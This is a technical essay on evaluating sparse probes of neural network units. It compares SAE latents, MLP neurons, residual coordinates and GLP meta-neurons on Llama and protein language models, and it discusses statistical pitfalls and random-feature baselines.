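Test data can easily influence choices made during a study. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of this kind, because they used test scores to decide which SAEs and values of k to study further. They think the leak matters little, since they relied on trends across many datasets.

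### AUC, accuracy and F1

The AUC doesn't require a cutoff, but accuracy and F1 do. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really have the concept, recall is the share of texts with the concept that get flagged, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Here is the first unit again, with three different cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
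|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is the same each time, but F1 ranges from 0.67 to 0.80. A difference in F1 between two units may therefore come from their cutoffs.

Accuracy also depends on how common the concept is. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues keep at least 20% of examples positive. On a task with 20% positives, a classifier that always predicts "no" has 80% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

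The AUC can also mislead because it doesn't depend on how common a concept is. A unit that is active on 95% of texts with a concept and 5% of texts without it has an AUC of 0.95. If half of all texts have the concept, then 95% of the texts that activate the unit have it. If only one text in a hundred has the concept, that share falls to 16%, and a person browsing the unit's activations on ordinary text would mostly see texts without the concept.

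Gurnee and colleagues used F1 as their main score because they cared more about the positive class, then looked at precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to something broader than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower.

They found both patterns in the largest model they studied, which has 6.9 billion parameters. One neuron is active on every passive verb in the dataset, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that act as adjectives. Another is active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both are fairly sensible units, but their boundaries differ from those of the grammatical category in ways that a single overall score would not show.

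### Using more than one unit

Suppose four texts contain the concept. One unit is 1 on two of them, a second unit is 1 on the other two, and each is 0 on all other texts. In half of the comparisons between a text with the concept and a text without it, the first unit is higher on the text with the concept. In the other half there is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second unit has the same AUC. But the sum of the two units is 1 on every text with the concept and 0 on every text without it, so a probe with k = 2 has an AUC of 1.

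An increase like this shows that the host or activation model represents the concept with several units, but it doesn't show why. Gurnee and colleagues describe three possibilities:

- **The concept is a union of narrower ones.** A model might have no neuron for athletes in general, only separate neurons for baseball players, footballers and so on.
- **The concept is a combination of broader ones.** A living female soccer player is someone who is alive, is female and plays soccer, and a model could have one neuron for each property. If every negative example lacks exactly one of the three, in equal numbers, then each neuron alone has an AUC of 0.67, and the sum of all three has an AUC of 1.
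- **The concept is in superposition.** Several polysemantic neurons respond to it together, as with "social security", and only their sum singles it out.

The first possibility, a union, is fairly easy to tell apart from the third, superposition, by looking at which units are active together. A typical example activates just one of the units in a union but several in superposition. This check can't distinguish superposition from the second possibility, where all the units are also active together.

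Choosing the units is also harder when k is greater than 1, because the k best individual units aren't necessarily the best set of k. Suppose a third unit is an exact copy of the first. All three have the same gap, so ranking by gap might select the first unit and its copy, which together still have an AUC of only 0.75.

Trying every set of k neurons quickly becomes impossible as k grows. A layer with 8,192 neurons has about 34 million pairs and 3 × 10^17 sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues compare several shortcuts. One can rank neurons by the gap, by their mutual information with the label (how much knowing the neuron's value reduces uncertainty about it), or by the size of their weights in a classifier that uses all neurons with an L1 penalty. They add adaptive thresholding, which fits a classifier to many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats until k are left. Because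 each fit uses the remaining neurons jointly, this method can account for overlap between them.

For small k, Gurnee and colleagues also use an exact method, optimal sparse probing, which finds the best set of k neurons and proves that no other set is better. To save time, they first discard neurons with small gaps, so the proof covers only the neurons that remain. They found that the simplest method, ranking neurons by gap, was comparable to the more complex ones, so Karvonen and colleagues use it in SAEBench.

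None of these methods finds every unit that carries a concept. If two units are copies of each other, the probe uses only one. A high score for a single-unit probe shows that at least one good detector exists. To find the rest, Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the neurons already found and probing again.

### What the first sparse probes found

Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, the part of speech of a word, and facts about people, such as their occupation. For each feature, they reduced k from 256 to 1 and recorded how well the probe did at the best layer.

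In early layers they found many features that are spread over a few polysemantic neurons, like the compound phrases described earlier. The weights support this reading. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, as small models of superposition predict. A neuron with such a constant stays inactive unless several of its inputs push it toward activating at once, which filters out weak interference from other features.

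Sparse probing has identified neurons in middle layers that seem dedicated to a broad property of the text. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron responds to it only in code written in Go. Two-word phrases are probably better suited to superposition than these broad properties, because only one such phrase can end at any given token. Properties such as "French" or "Python code" apply to long stretches of text alongside many others, so confusing them would probably do more harm to the model's predictions.

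Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but this varied a lot between features. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Those for parts of speech and compound phrases barely changed, and some of the simplest features, such as capitalisation, were most concentrated in the smallest models.

The proposed explanation is that larger models learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, but can also split a broad feature into several narrow ones. A small model may have one neuron for text in capitals, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text. The best single neuron for "capitals" then scores lower in the larger model, even though that model makes finer distinctions. All seven models belong to one family and had the same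 training data, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### The 113 tasks

Luo and colleagues test their units on 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues put together. Thirty of them reuse data from Gurnee and colleagues, including all 21 compound phrases. The others cover a wide range:

- **People and places:** whether an athlete plays baseball, whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a place is in Manhattan
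- **Language:** whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence contradicts another
- **Knowledge:** whether the answer to a science question is correct
- **Topic and source:** whether an article is about politics, whether a message is spam, whether code is in Python
- **Tone:** whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet expresses worry

Some texts are only a few tokens long. In the basketball task, one positive example is "Jimmy Butler" and one negative example is "Steve Balboni". Neither name reveals the sport, so the host must already contain information about these people. A low score from a sparse probe could therefore mean that the host lacks this information, rather than that it spreads the information over many units. A dense probe helps distinguish these explanations, because it should also score low if the information is missing.

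The 113 tasks aren't a representative sample of concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues collected the datasets for other purposes and later discarded some. The tasks also aren't all independent, since many come in groups: three classify places by country, and three classify documents by type of cancer. A method that does well on one task in a group will probably do well on the others.

### Two versions of the benchmark

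SAE researchers now use two versions of sparse probing, the original SAEBench test and sae-probes. SAEBench later added sae-probes, which is based on the 113 tasks. According to its PyPI page, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the package works with any SAE that loads in SAELens, a common software library. The package can also limit the training data or make the classes unequal, but the page recommends the normal setting for standard comparisons.

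| | Original SAEBench test | Kantamneni and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 35, from 5 datasets | 113 |
| Text length | At most 128 tokens | At most 1,024 tokens |
| Where units are read | Average over tokens | Last token |
| Training examples per task | 4,000 | Up to 1,024 |
| Test examples per task | 1,000 | At least 100; 1,945 on average |
| Classifier | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with a tuned L1 penalty |
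| Main score | Accuracy | AUC |

The five datasets in the original test cover professions, product reviews, natural languages, programming languages and news topics. These are mostly properties of a whole text, so averaging suits them. For source code, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters, because many files open with a licence notice that could reveal the label.

Chanin (2026) compared the two versions in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found sae-probes more reliable. Their scores aren't interchangeable. For the same SAE, using five latents instead of one raised accuracy from 0.722 to 0.852 on the original test, but from 0.763 to 0.800 on sae-probes. The benefit of using more latents looks more than three times as large on the original test.

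Luo and colleagues use the 113 tasks but choose the unit differently. At k = 1, the method of Kantamneni and colleagues takes the latent with the largest gap, whereas Luo and colleagues try 512 candidates and keep the one that does best on validation data. This more thorough search can find a better latent in the same SAE for the same task.

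## Comparing the scores of different kinds of unit

Luo and colleagues ran this search on all four kinds of unit in both Llama models. For each task they recorded the test AUC of the best unit of each kind, then averaged over the 113 tasks:

| Unit | Llama 1B | 95% interval | Llama 8B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73–0.79 |
| Residual coordinate | 0.77 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
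| MLP neuron | 0.79 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.84 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84–0.89 |

Meta-neurons are, on average, the best single detectors in both host models, but scores vary a lot between tasks. In Llama 8B, the best meta-neuron scores 0.99 for baseball players and only 0.74 for contradiction.

SAE latents score lowest, although SAE training is the only one of these methods that pushes units to be sparse. They score well below residual coordinates in Llama 1B and about the same in Llama 8B. Since residual coordinates are fairly arbitrary mixtures, 0.77 is roughly the score that a search through a few thousand such mixtures can reach on these tasks. Meta-neurons exceed that baseline by 0.07 in Llama 1B and 0.10 in Llama 8B, which is much less than their lead over 0.5.

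MLP neurons score higher than the other two baselines and don't require training a second network. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the host already separates concepts to some extent. Meta-neurons score 0.05 higher than MLP neurons on each host. For Llama 1B, achieving that gain requires a GLP with 3.3 billion parameters, about three times as many as the host.

Luo and colleagues also point out that the meta-neurons for Llama 1B outscore every kind of raw unit in Llama 8B. They suggest a GLP could be an alternative to a larger language model for people who want readable units. But the lead over Llama 8B's MLP neurons is only 0.02, and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

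### How fair the comparison is

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means drawing 113 tasks at random from the original 113, allowing repeats, and averaging their scores. Repeating this many times gives many averages, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of them. Luo and colleagues give a separate interval for each kind of unit, and the intervals for meta-neurons and MLP neurons overlap slightly on both hosts.

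That overlap is weak evidence of which kind is better, because most of the width of the ranges comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose one kind of unit scores 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00 on three tasks and another scores 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. Their ranges overlap heavily, but the first kind scores 0.05 higher on every task. A paired comparison, which uses the difference on each task, would show this.

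The lead over MLP neurons is probably real, even without pairing the scores by task. If we treat the two averages as independent, the published intervals give a standard error of about 0.02 for their difference, so a lead of 0.05 is about two and a half standard errors. Pairing would normally make the estimate more precise, because a task that is hard for one kind of unit tends to be hard for the others. But the calculation also treats all 113 tasks as independent of each other, which they aren't.

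The result for SAEs depends on which SAE is used. Luo and colleagues used one TopK SAE for Llama 1B and one SAE from the public Llama Scope collection for Llama 8B. Kantamneni and colleagues compared all the available SAEs for one layer of another host, Gemma-2-9B. They found that the number of latents hardly mattered, but SAEs with a higher L0 (more active latents per token) gave better probes. The scores of 0.70 and 0.76 are therefore results for two particular SAEs, and others might do better.

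Sparsity can also lower an SAE latent's AUC without making the latent a worse match for any concept. Suppose a latent is active on half of the texts with a concept and 5% of the texts without it, and always has the same value when active. In a balanced dataset, 91% of the texts that activate it have the concept, so it is quite exclusive to that concept. But its AUC is only 0.725, because almost half the comparisons are ties at zero. MLP neurons and meta-neurons are almost never exactly zero, so they can still rank texts on which they respond weakly. Reading only the last token makes the problem worse, since a latent may have been active earlier in the text.

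GLPs are also much deeper and larger than the SAEs. An SAE latent takes a single layer to compute, while a meta-neuron in the last block of the largest GLP comes after 23 other blocks. For Llama 1B, the SAE has 0.1 billion parameters and the GLP has 3.3 billion. For Llama 8B, the SAE has 1.0 billion and the GLP has 3.4 billion. The comparison is useful for choosing between existing tools, but it doesn't show that the GLP's units are better because it learned to remove noise, since a deep encoder with a different training objective might do as well. Testing an untrained network of the same shape would show how much comes from the architecture alone.

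Finally, a unit can score well on some tasks by tracking something other than the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found one SAE latent with an AUC of 1.00 on a task about whether a text is short and about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics. They classify it as a length detector. Any kind of unit can benefit from a flaw like this, so it doesn't obviously favour one kind over another, but it makes all the averages harder to interpret.

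### Using every unit at once

The differences between kinds of unit look very different when a probe can use all of them. These are the dense-probe results of Luo and colleagues, along with how much AUC is lost by going from all the units to the best one:

| Units | Llama 1B, all units | Loss with one unit | Llama 8B, all units | Loss with one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.15 | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.14 |
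| Residual coordinates | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.15 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | 0.17 |
| MLP neurons | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.14 | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | 0.12 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.08 | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) | 0.07 |

The meta-neurons no longer score higher than the host's own units. But limiting the probe to one unit still lowers their score only about half as much as it lowers the scores of the other kinds.

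The earlier example of a concept that raises 400 residual coordinates by 0.25 each shows how this can happen. Without added noise, and if the coordinates otherwise vary independently, each has an AUC of 0.57, but their sum has an AUC of almost 1. A dense probe on the residual stream can learn that sum. If a meta-neuron computes the same sum, a probe on that single unit does as well as the dense probe, even though the unit adds no information to what is in the residual stream.

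A GLP computes its meta-neurons from the activation and random noise, so they can't contain any information about the text that the activation lacks. But the GLP could make that information easier for a linear probe to use. For example, a concept might be present whenever two coordinates have the same sign. No weighted sum can detect that, but a unit that multiplies the coordinates can. If many of the 113 concepts were like this, a dense probe on meta-neurons would score higher than one on residual coordinates. The two score the same, so a linear probe could already read most of these concepts from the residual coordinates.

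Luo and colleagues conclude that single-unit probes are the more informative test for these tasks, since dense probes leave little room for improvement. That is reasonable if the question is how well units concentrate a concept. But with so little room for improvement, we can't use these tasks to test whether a GLP makes concepts readable that a linear probe on the host would miss.

In the dense results, the AUC for SAE latents is 0.07 below that of residual coordinates in Llama 1B and 0.04 below in Llama 8B, even though the probe can use every latent. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and some of what it leaves out seems to matter for these concepts. Overfitting could also explain the gap, since the probe has so many inputs, but the GLP for Llama 1B has twelve times as many units as the SAE and shows no such drop. Missing information may therefore account for part of the SAE's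 poor single-unit score.

If someone already has labels, the dense probe is a strong alternative to a single unit. Its output is also a single number, and on the raw activations of Llama 1B it scores 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best meta-neuron. A good unit is useful because it exists before anyone has labelled the concept.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on all 256 dimensions of a physics model's representation predicted the error in reconstructing a neutrino's direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent in an SAE trained on the model passed the tests for that concept. However, the SAE had separate latents for two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis, which also needs no labels, merged into one direction.

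### A replication with proteins

Hinjos and Urcelay repeated the single-unit comparison on the 8-million- and 650-million-parameter versions of ESM-2, a language model for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 treats each amino acid in the chain, called a residue, as a token.

The concepts were 110 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that human curators review. Each annotation marks particular residues. Of the 110, 92 are domains or motifs, which are stretches of the chain with a known structure or function. The other 18 cover chemical modifications, structural elements such as helices, signals for where in the cell a protein goes, and active sites. Hinjos and Urcelay fixed the list before running any probes and without looking at the GLP's output.

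The negative examples came from the same proteins as the positive ones, so a unit had to distinguish the residues inside a domain from those outside it. With negatives from other proteins, a unit that responded to a protein family could have scored well on every domain common in that family without locating any of them. Units were chosen on half of the proteins and tested on the other half. The GLP's training data excluded all the evaluation proteins. This mattered because about 98% of them also appear in the database from which the training data came.

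For the SAE baseline they used latents that an earlier project, InterPLM, had released for the same layers:

| Unit | 8M host, AUC | 650M host, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.845 (0.826–0.865) | 0.872 (0.850–0.893) |
| Residual coordinate | 0.833 (0.815–0.850) | 0.872 (0.852–0.891) |
| MLP neuron | 0.877 (0.859–0.894) | 0.850 (0.829–0.871) |
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 (0.887–0.918) | 0.932 (0.917–0.946) |

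Meta-neurons also lead when the units are compared concept by concept. On the smaller host, the best meta-neuron outscored the best SAE latent on 104 of 110 concepts, the best MLP neuron on 92 and the best residual coordinate on 106. On the larger host, the figures were 105, 109 and 102 respectively. Such a consistent lead is very unlikely to come from chance results on a few concepts.

The order of the other three kinds is less stable. MLP neurons rank second on the smaller host, as in both Llama models, but last on the larger one. So the finding that raw neurons beat SAE latents does not hold for every host.

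A unit can outscore the others and still match a concept poorly. For turns, places where the protein chain changes direction, the best meta-neuron beats every SAE latent on both hosts, but its AUC is only about 0.60. For disulfide bonds, which link two parts of a protein, the best meta-neuron reaches 0.997 on the smaller host.

Two choices may have helped the GLP. Hinjos and Urcelay read each meta-neuron at three noise levels and searched all the readings for the best unit. This gave 92,160 candidates on the smaller host, compared with 10,240 SAE latents. Even with a separate test set, a larger pool is more likely to contain a good unit. They also compared units only by AUC across all the concepts, whereas InterPLM mainly uses a version of F1 that accounts for whole domains. They say they can't claim the ranking would be the same with that measure. This could matter a good deal for SAE latents,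 which lose AUC whenever they are inactive on part of a domain.

The lead also holds only for concepts that are either present or absent. Hinjos and Urcelay tested ten continuous properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight and electric charge. They averaged each unit's activation over a protein's residues and measured its Spearman correlation with each property, which is 1 if the proteins are in the same order when sorted by either one and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

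| Unit | 8M host, correlation | 650M host, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Residual coordinate | 0.478 | 0.373 |
| MLP neuron | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Meta-neuron | 0.669 | 0.555 |

On the larger host, the SAE does slightly better on average. It is ahead on five properties, the GLP is ahead on four, and they tie to three decimal places on one. The GLP may score lower here because it was trained on 100 million activations, compared with 500 million for the smaller host's GLP. But it still leads on the 110 annotations, so less training can't be the whole explanation unless continuous properties need more training than the annotations do.

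### Concentration or new content

A meta-neuron could score higher than every SAE latent on a concept because it captures something the SAE misses, or because the SAE spreads the same information across several latents, for instance by splitting the concept into narrower ones. Hinjos and Urcelay used two tests to distinguish these explanations, on the 104 and 105 concepts where the GLP had scored higher than the SAE.

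The first test is the regression mentioned earlier. For the median concept, all the latents together explained 76% of the winning meta-neuron's variance (R²) on the smaller host and 73% on the larger one. For the middle half of concepts, R² ranged from 71% to 84% on the smaller host and from 63% to 80% on the larger one.

The second test checks how well the latents predict the concept, rather than the meta-neuron's exact value. Hinjos and Urcelay trained joint probes on the 2, 5, 10 or 20 latents with the largest gaps between positive and negative residues, and recorded the smallest number of latents whose probe matched the meta-neuron's AUC.

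| Latents needed to match the meta-neuron | 8M host, concepts | 650M host, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| No match with up to 20 | 10 | 4 |

For 94 of 104 concepts on the smaller host and 101 of 105 on the larger one, 20 or fewer latents were enough. The median concept needed ten latents on the smaller host and five on the larger.

Most of the failures were small, with a median shortfall of about 0.004 in AUC. The biggest was for proton acceptors, a type of active site, where the joint probe on the smaller host fell short by 0.171. Its AUC was about 0.63, while the best single latent reached 0.715. The latents with the largest gaps probably weren't the most useful ones, so this shortfall looks more like a weakness of the test than a concept missing from the SAE. The biggest shortfall on the larger host was 0.054, for a different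 concept.

The two tests can disagree. For the SH2 domain on the smaller host, the latents explain only 17% of the meta-neuron's variance, yet ten of them detect the domain just as well. Much of the meta-neuron's activity there can't be read linearly from the SAE, but that part isn't needed to detect SH2, so a low R² is poor evidence that the meta-neuron carries new information about the concept. For disulfide bonds, all the latents together explain 96% of the variance, but the chosen 20 don't quite match the meta-neuron's AUC of 0.997. A failed match is therefore poor evidence that the SAE lacks the information.

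The second test rather favours the SAE. The joint probe uses labels to set a weight for each of up to 20 latents, and a match in any of four attempts, judged on the test data, is enough. The meta-neuron's weights are learned without labels. The result shows that the SAE contains the information, but not that someone browsing its latents one at a time would recognise the concept.

Both tests support Hinjos and Urcelay's conclusion that meta-neurons mainly concentrate information. The dense-probe results on the Llama models also support the broader point that the information was already in the host. They differ from the two tests on how much of it an SAE retains, since the dense SAE probes were clearly worse than the dense GLP probes. The protein tests only measured whether SAE latents could match one meta-neuron, which is easier than matching all of them.

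### Whether SAE latents help when data are poor

If a few latents capture a concept, a probe built on them has few weights to learn, so it should need fewer labels and be less affected by bad ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on the 113 tasks with Gemma-2-9B. Their main probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three widths, and they weren't looking for a single matching unit.

Trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would make SAEs look good partly by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best validation AUC for each task, which they call the "quiver of arrows" approach. The practitioner first chooses among five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The practitioner then chooses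 again with SAE probes added to the list. The change in test AUC is the benefit of having SAEs.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUC fell slightly. Test AUC can fall because the method that scores best on validation data sometimes does worse than another method on test data.

They then made the data worse in four ways:

| Problem | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
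|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 mixtures, from 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | 11 levels, from no flipped labels to half of them | Worse on average than logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

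Under label noise or distribution shift, validation data are a poor guide to test performance, so a practitioner could not reliably use them to choose a probe. For these settings, the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations.

The practitioner often chose SAE probes when data were very scarce, but this is weak evidence that they were better. With so few examples, several methods had a perfect validation score, and the practitioner's rule was to break ties in favour of SAEs.

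Testing under distribution shift can show that a latent that seems to match a concept does not. One latent had an AUC of 0.99 for spotting the phrase "living room" in the original English test texts, but its AUC dropped to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one, so it is a good detector of the English phrase but not of living rooms in general.

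The probes may also fail in this way because they rely on irrelevant latents that happen to help on the training data. To check, the researchers had one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks and another rank them by relevance. Dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a question-answering task, but lowered it for a task about politicians. The gains were small compared with what the probes had lost in the shift, so the bigger problem seems to be that the latents themselves are too narrow.

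Kantamneni and colleagues also found no benefit in Llama-3.1-8B when data were scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were noisy. They did not repeat the distribution-shift test on that model.

SAEs could still be useful despite these results. A probe on raw activations can combine thousands of coordinates to fit the labels, and it can use any shortcut in the dataset to do so. Even an ideal SAE, with one latent for each feature the host uses, could score lower than the probe on a concept that mixes many features. The host might also represent a concept most simply in a layer other than the one tested. And SAEs are meant partly for finding concepts nobody has thought to label, which a test with labels can't measure.

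Still, if an SAE had a latent for each labelled concept, a handful of examples should be enough to pick it out, while a dense probe would struggle to set thousands of weights. The lack of an average gain in the scarce-data test suggests that such latents are uncommon for these concepts, or that they lose more information than this advantage can make up for. Meta-neurons concentrate the same concepts better, so they might do better with few labels, but Luo and colleagues tested them only under ordinary conditions.

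## Ruling out chance, selection and random features

The score for each kind of unit is that of the best unit a search found. The largest GLP of Luo and colleagues has 196,608 meta-neurons, and in a pool that size some units will look good by luck. Others will really overlap with a concept, even though training didn't cause the overlap. A held-out test set corrects for luck but not for this accidental overlap, which requires a comparison with random units.

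### The best of many useless units

Suppose a unit has nothing to do with a concept, and we score it on 50 texts with the concept and 50 without. Its AUC is 0.5 on average but varies from sample to sample. With m positive examples, n negative examples and no ties, the standard deviation is

√((m + n + 1)/(12mn))

which here is √(101/30,000), or about 0.058.

These scores roughly follow a bell curve, on which one value in 10,000 lies more than 3.72 standard deviations above the average. The best of 10,000 independent useless units should therefore score about 0.5 + 3.72 × 0.058 = 0.72. One value in 196,608 lies more than 4.41 standard deviations above the average, so the best of that many units should score about 0.76. If low values also count as evidence for the concept, each unit has two chances to score well, which raises the expected best score by roughly another 0.01.

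The number of examples matters far more than the number of units. With 512 texts in each class, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the best of 196,608 useless units scores only 0.58.

Real units aren't independent, which makes the problem milder. If the 196,608 units came in groups of 20 near-copies, there would be only about 10,000 separate chances for a lucky match, and the best score would drop back to 0.72. Nobody knows in advance how much the units overlap, but repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole search accounts for it. Shuffling preserves the relations between units but destroys their relation to the concept, so the average best score across the shuffled runs estimates the best score expected by chance.

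On a held-out test set, the useless unit that scored 0.76 by luck will score 0.5 on average. Good units also need to be tested on held-out texts, because picking the best one inflates its score too. If 100 independent units all have a true AUC of 0.80, the best of them will score about 0.90 on a sample of 50 positive and 50 negative texts, then about 0.80 on new texts.

Both GLP papers report scores on held-out examples, so this kind of luck can't explain their results. However, Luo and colleagues tune the noise level and don't specify which data they tuned it on. There are only a few levels to try, so any inflation of the scores should be slight.

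### Labels that travel with something else

A test set does not reveal a flaw in the training labels if its own labels have the same flaw. Suppose 90% of the French texts in a dataset are about politics, but only 10% of the other texts are. A unit that is active only on political texts gets an AUC of 0.90 for "French" on both training and test data, however many texts there are.

Matching the negative examples to the positive ones fixes this. If 90% of the non-French texts are also about politics, the politics unit's score drops to 0.5, while a real French unit keeps its score. One can also compare French political texts only with non-French ones about politics, without changing the dataset.

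Length is a common confound, as with the SAE latent that seemed to detect news topics. Hinjos and Urcelay had this problem with electric charge. A protein's net charge is a sum over its residues, so ranking proteins by charge largely ranks them by length. They divided by length before building a direction for steering charge, but they describe no such correction for the probing test, whose properties include net charge and molecular weight. A unit that tracks length could do well on both properties.

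Matching removes only the differences that researchers chose to match. The protein study took its negatives from the same proteins as its positives, which doesn't control for position in the chain. Some of the annotations mark signals that direct a protein to a part of the cell. These signals are often at the start of the chain, so a unit that responds to position could still score well on them.

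### Random features that pass a fair test

A random direction in activation space nearly always overlaps slightly with a concept's direction. This overlap is real, so it persists on new texts.

Suppose a concept shifts the average activation by three standard deviations along one direction. A dense probe would then have an AUC of 0.98. If activations vary equally in all 2,048 dimensions, the best of 196,608 random directions reaches only about 0.58. But if nearly all the variation lies in 100 dimensions, the best random direction aligns more closely with the concept's direction within them and reaches about 0.82.

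Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far random features get in practice. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, alongside versions in which part of the SAE had to stay random:

- The frozen decoder has random output directions that never change. Training can still adjust the encoder, so the SAE learns when to use each random direction.
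- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random output directions. They can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).
- The frozen encoder has random input directions. Each latent reads a fixed random mixture of the activation, and training sets only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.

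These results are for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. The probing test is the original SAEBench version, scored by accuracy with a single latent.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
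| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test replaces the values of some latents on the token "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". A good swap changes the host model's answer about which country the city is in, but not its answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken there.

Another test used automated interpretability. One language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so the score expected by chance is 0.5. The random baselines reached 0.87, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs.

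Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But those scores come from two different baselines, the 0.69 from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and neither does that well on both tests. Trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With three seeds each, a comparison without a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

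The gap is wider at layer 19 of the same host model, where the fully trained SAE of this type scores 0.81 on probing and the best random baseline scores 0.76.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for detection, because a probe uses a latent's value, which depends on the encoder and not the decoder. The two frozen-decoder versions still train the encoder, so their good probing scores don't show that random detectors work well. The frozen encoder's detectors are random apart from their thresholds, and they score 0.64. That is 0.14 above the guessing level of 0.5, a little over 60% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

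The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost at right angles to any given concept. A vector that keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with its start can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with the concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a vector has essentially no chance of lining up exactly with an arbitrary feature, but a similarity of 0.6 could be enough to steer with. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the maximum similarity with the concept to 0.31. The causal editing score then falls from 0.73 to 0.68, which is still close to the trained SAE's score, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the loose limit.

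Automated interpretability scores separate the frozen encoder from the others much more clearly. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents score above 0.7. Some of those latents have sensible descriptions, so a few convincing examples are poor evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and that criticism is persuasive. An accuracy of 0.7 on this benchmark means little until we know what a random SAE of the same size scores.

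Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks includes a harsher control. He gave an SAE entirely random weights and set its threshold so that as many latents were active as in a trained SAE for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. He also shuffled the trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents.

| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probing test, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
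| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder does not change the probing results, which confirms that probing uses only the encoder. The random SAE does clearly worse on every test.

The two studies' results differ less than their summaries suggest. With five latents, the frozen encoder of Korznikov and colleagues scores 0.12 below the trained SAE on the original probing test, and Chanin's random SAE scores 0.11 below. Both studies also show how high the random baseline is. Without that comparison, a reader could easily take a score of 0.74 as evidence of a weak but meaningful SAE.

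### Sparse autoencoders on random hosts

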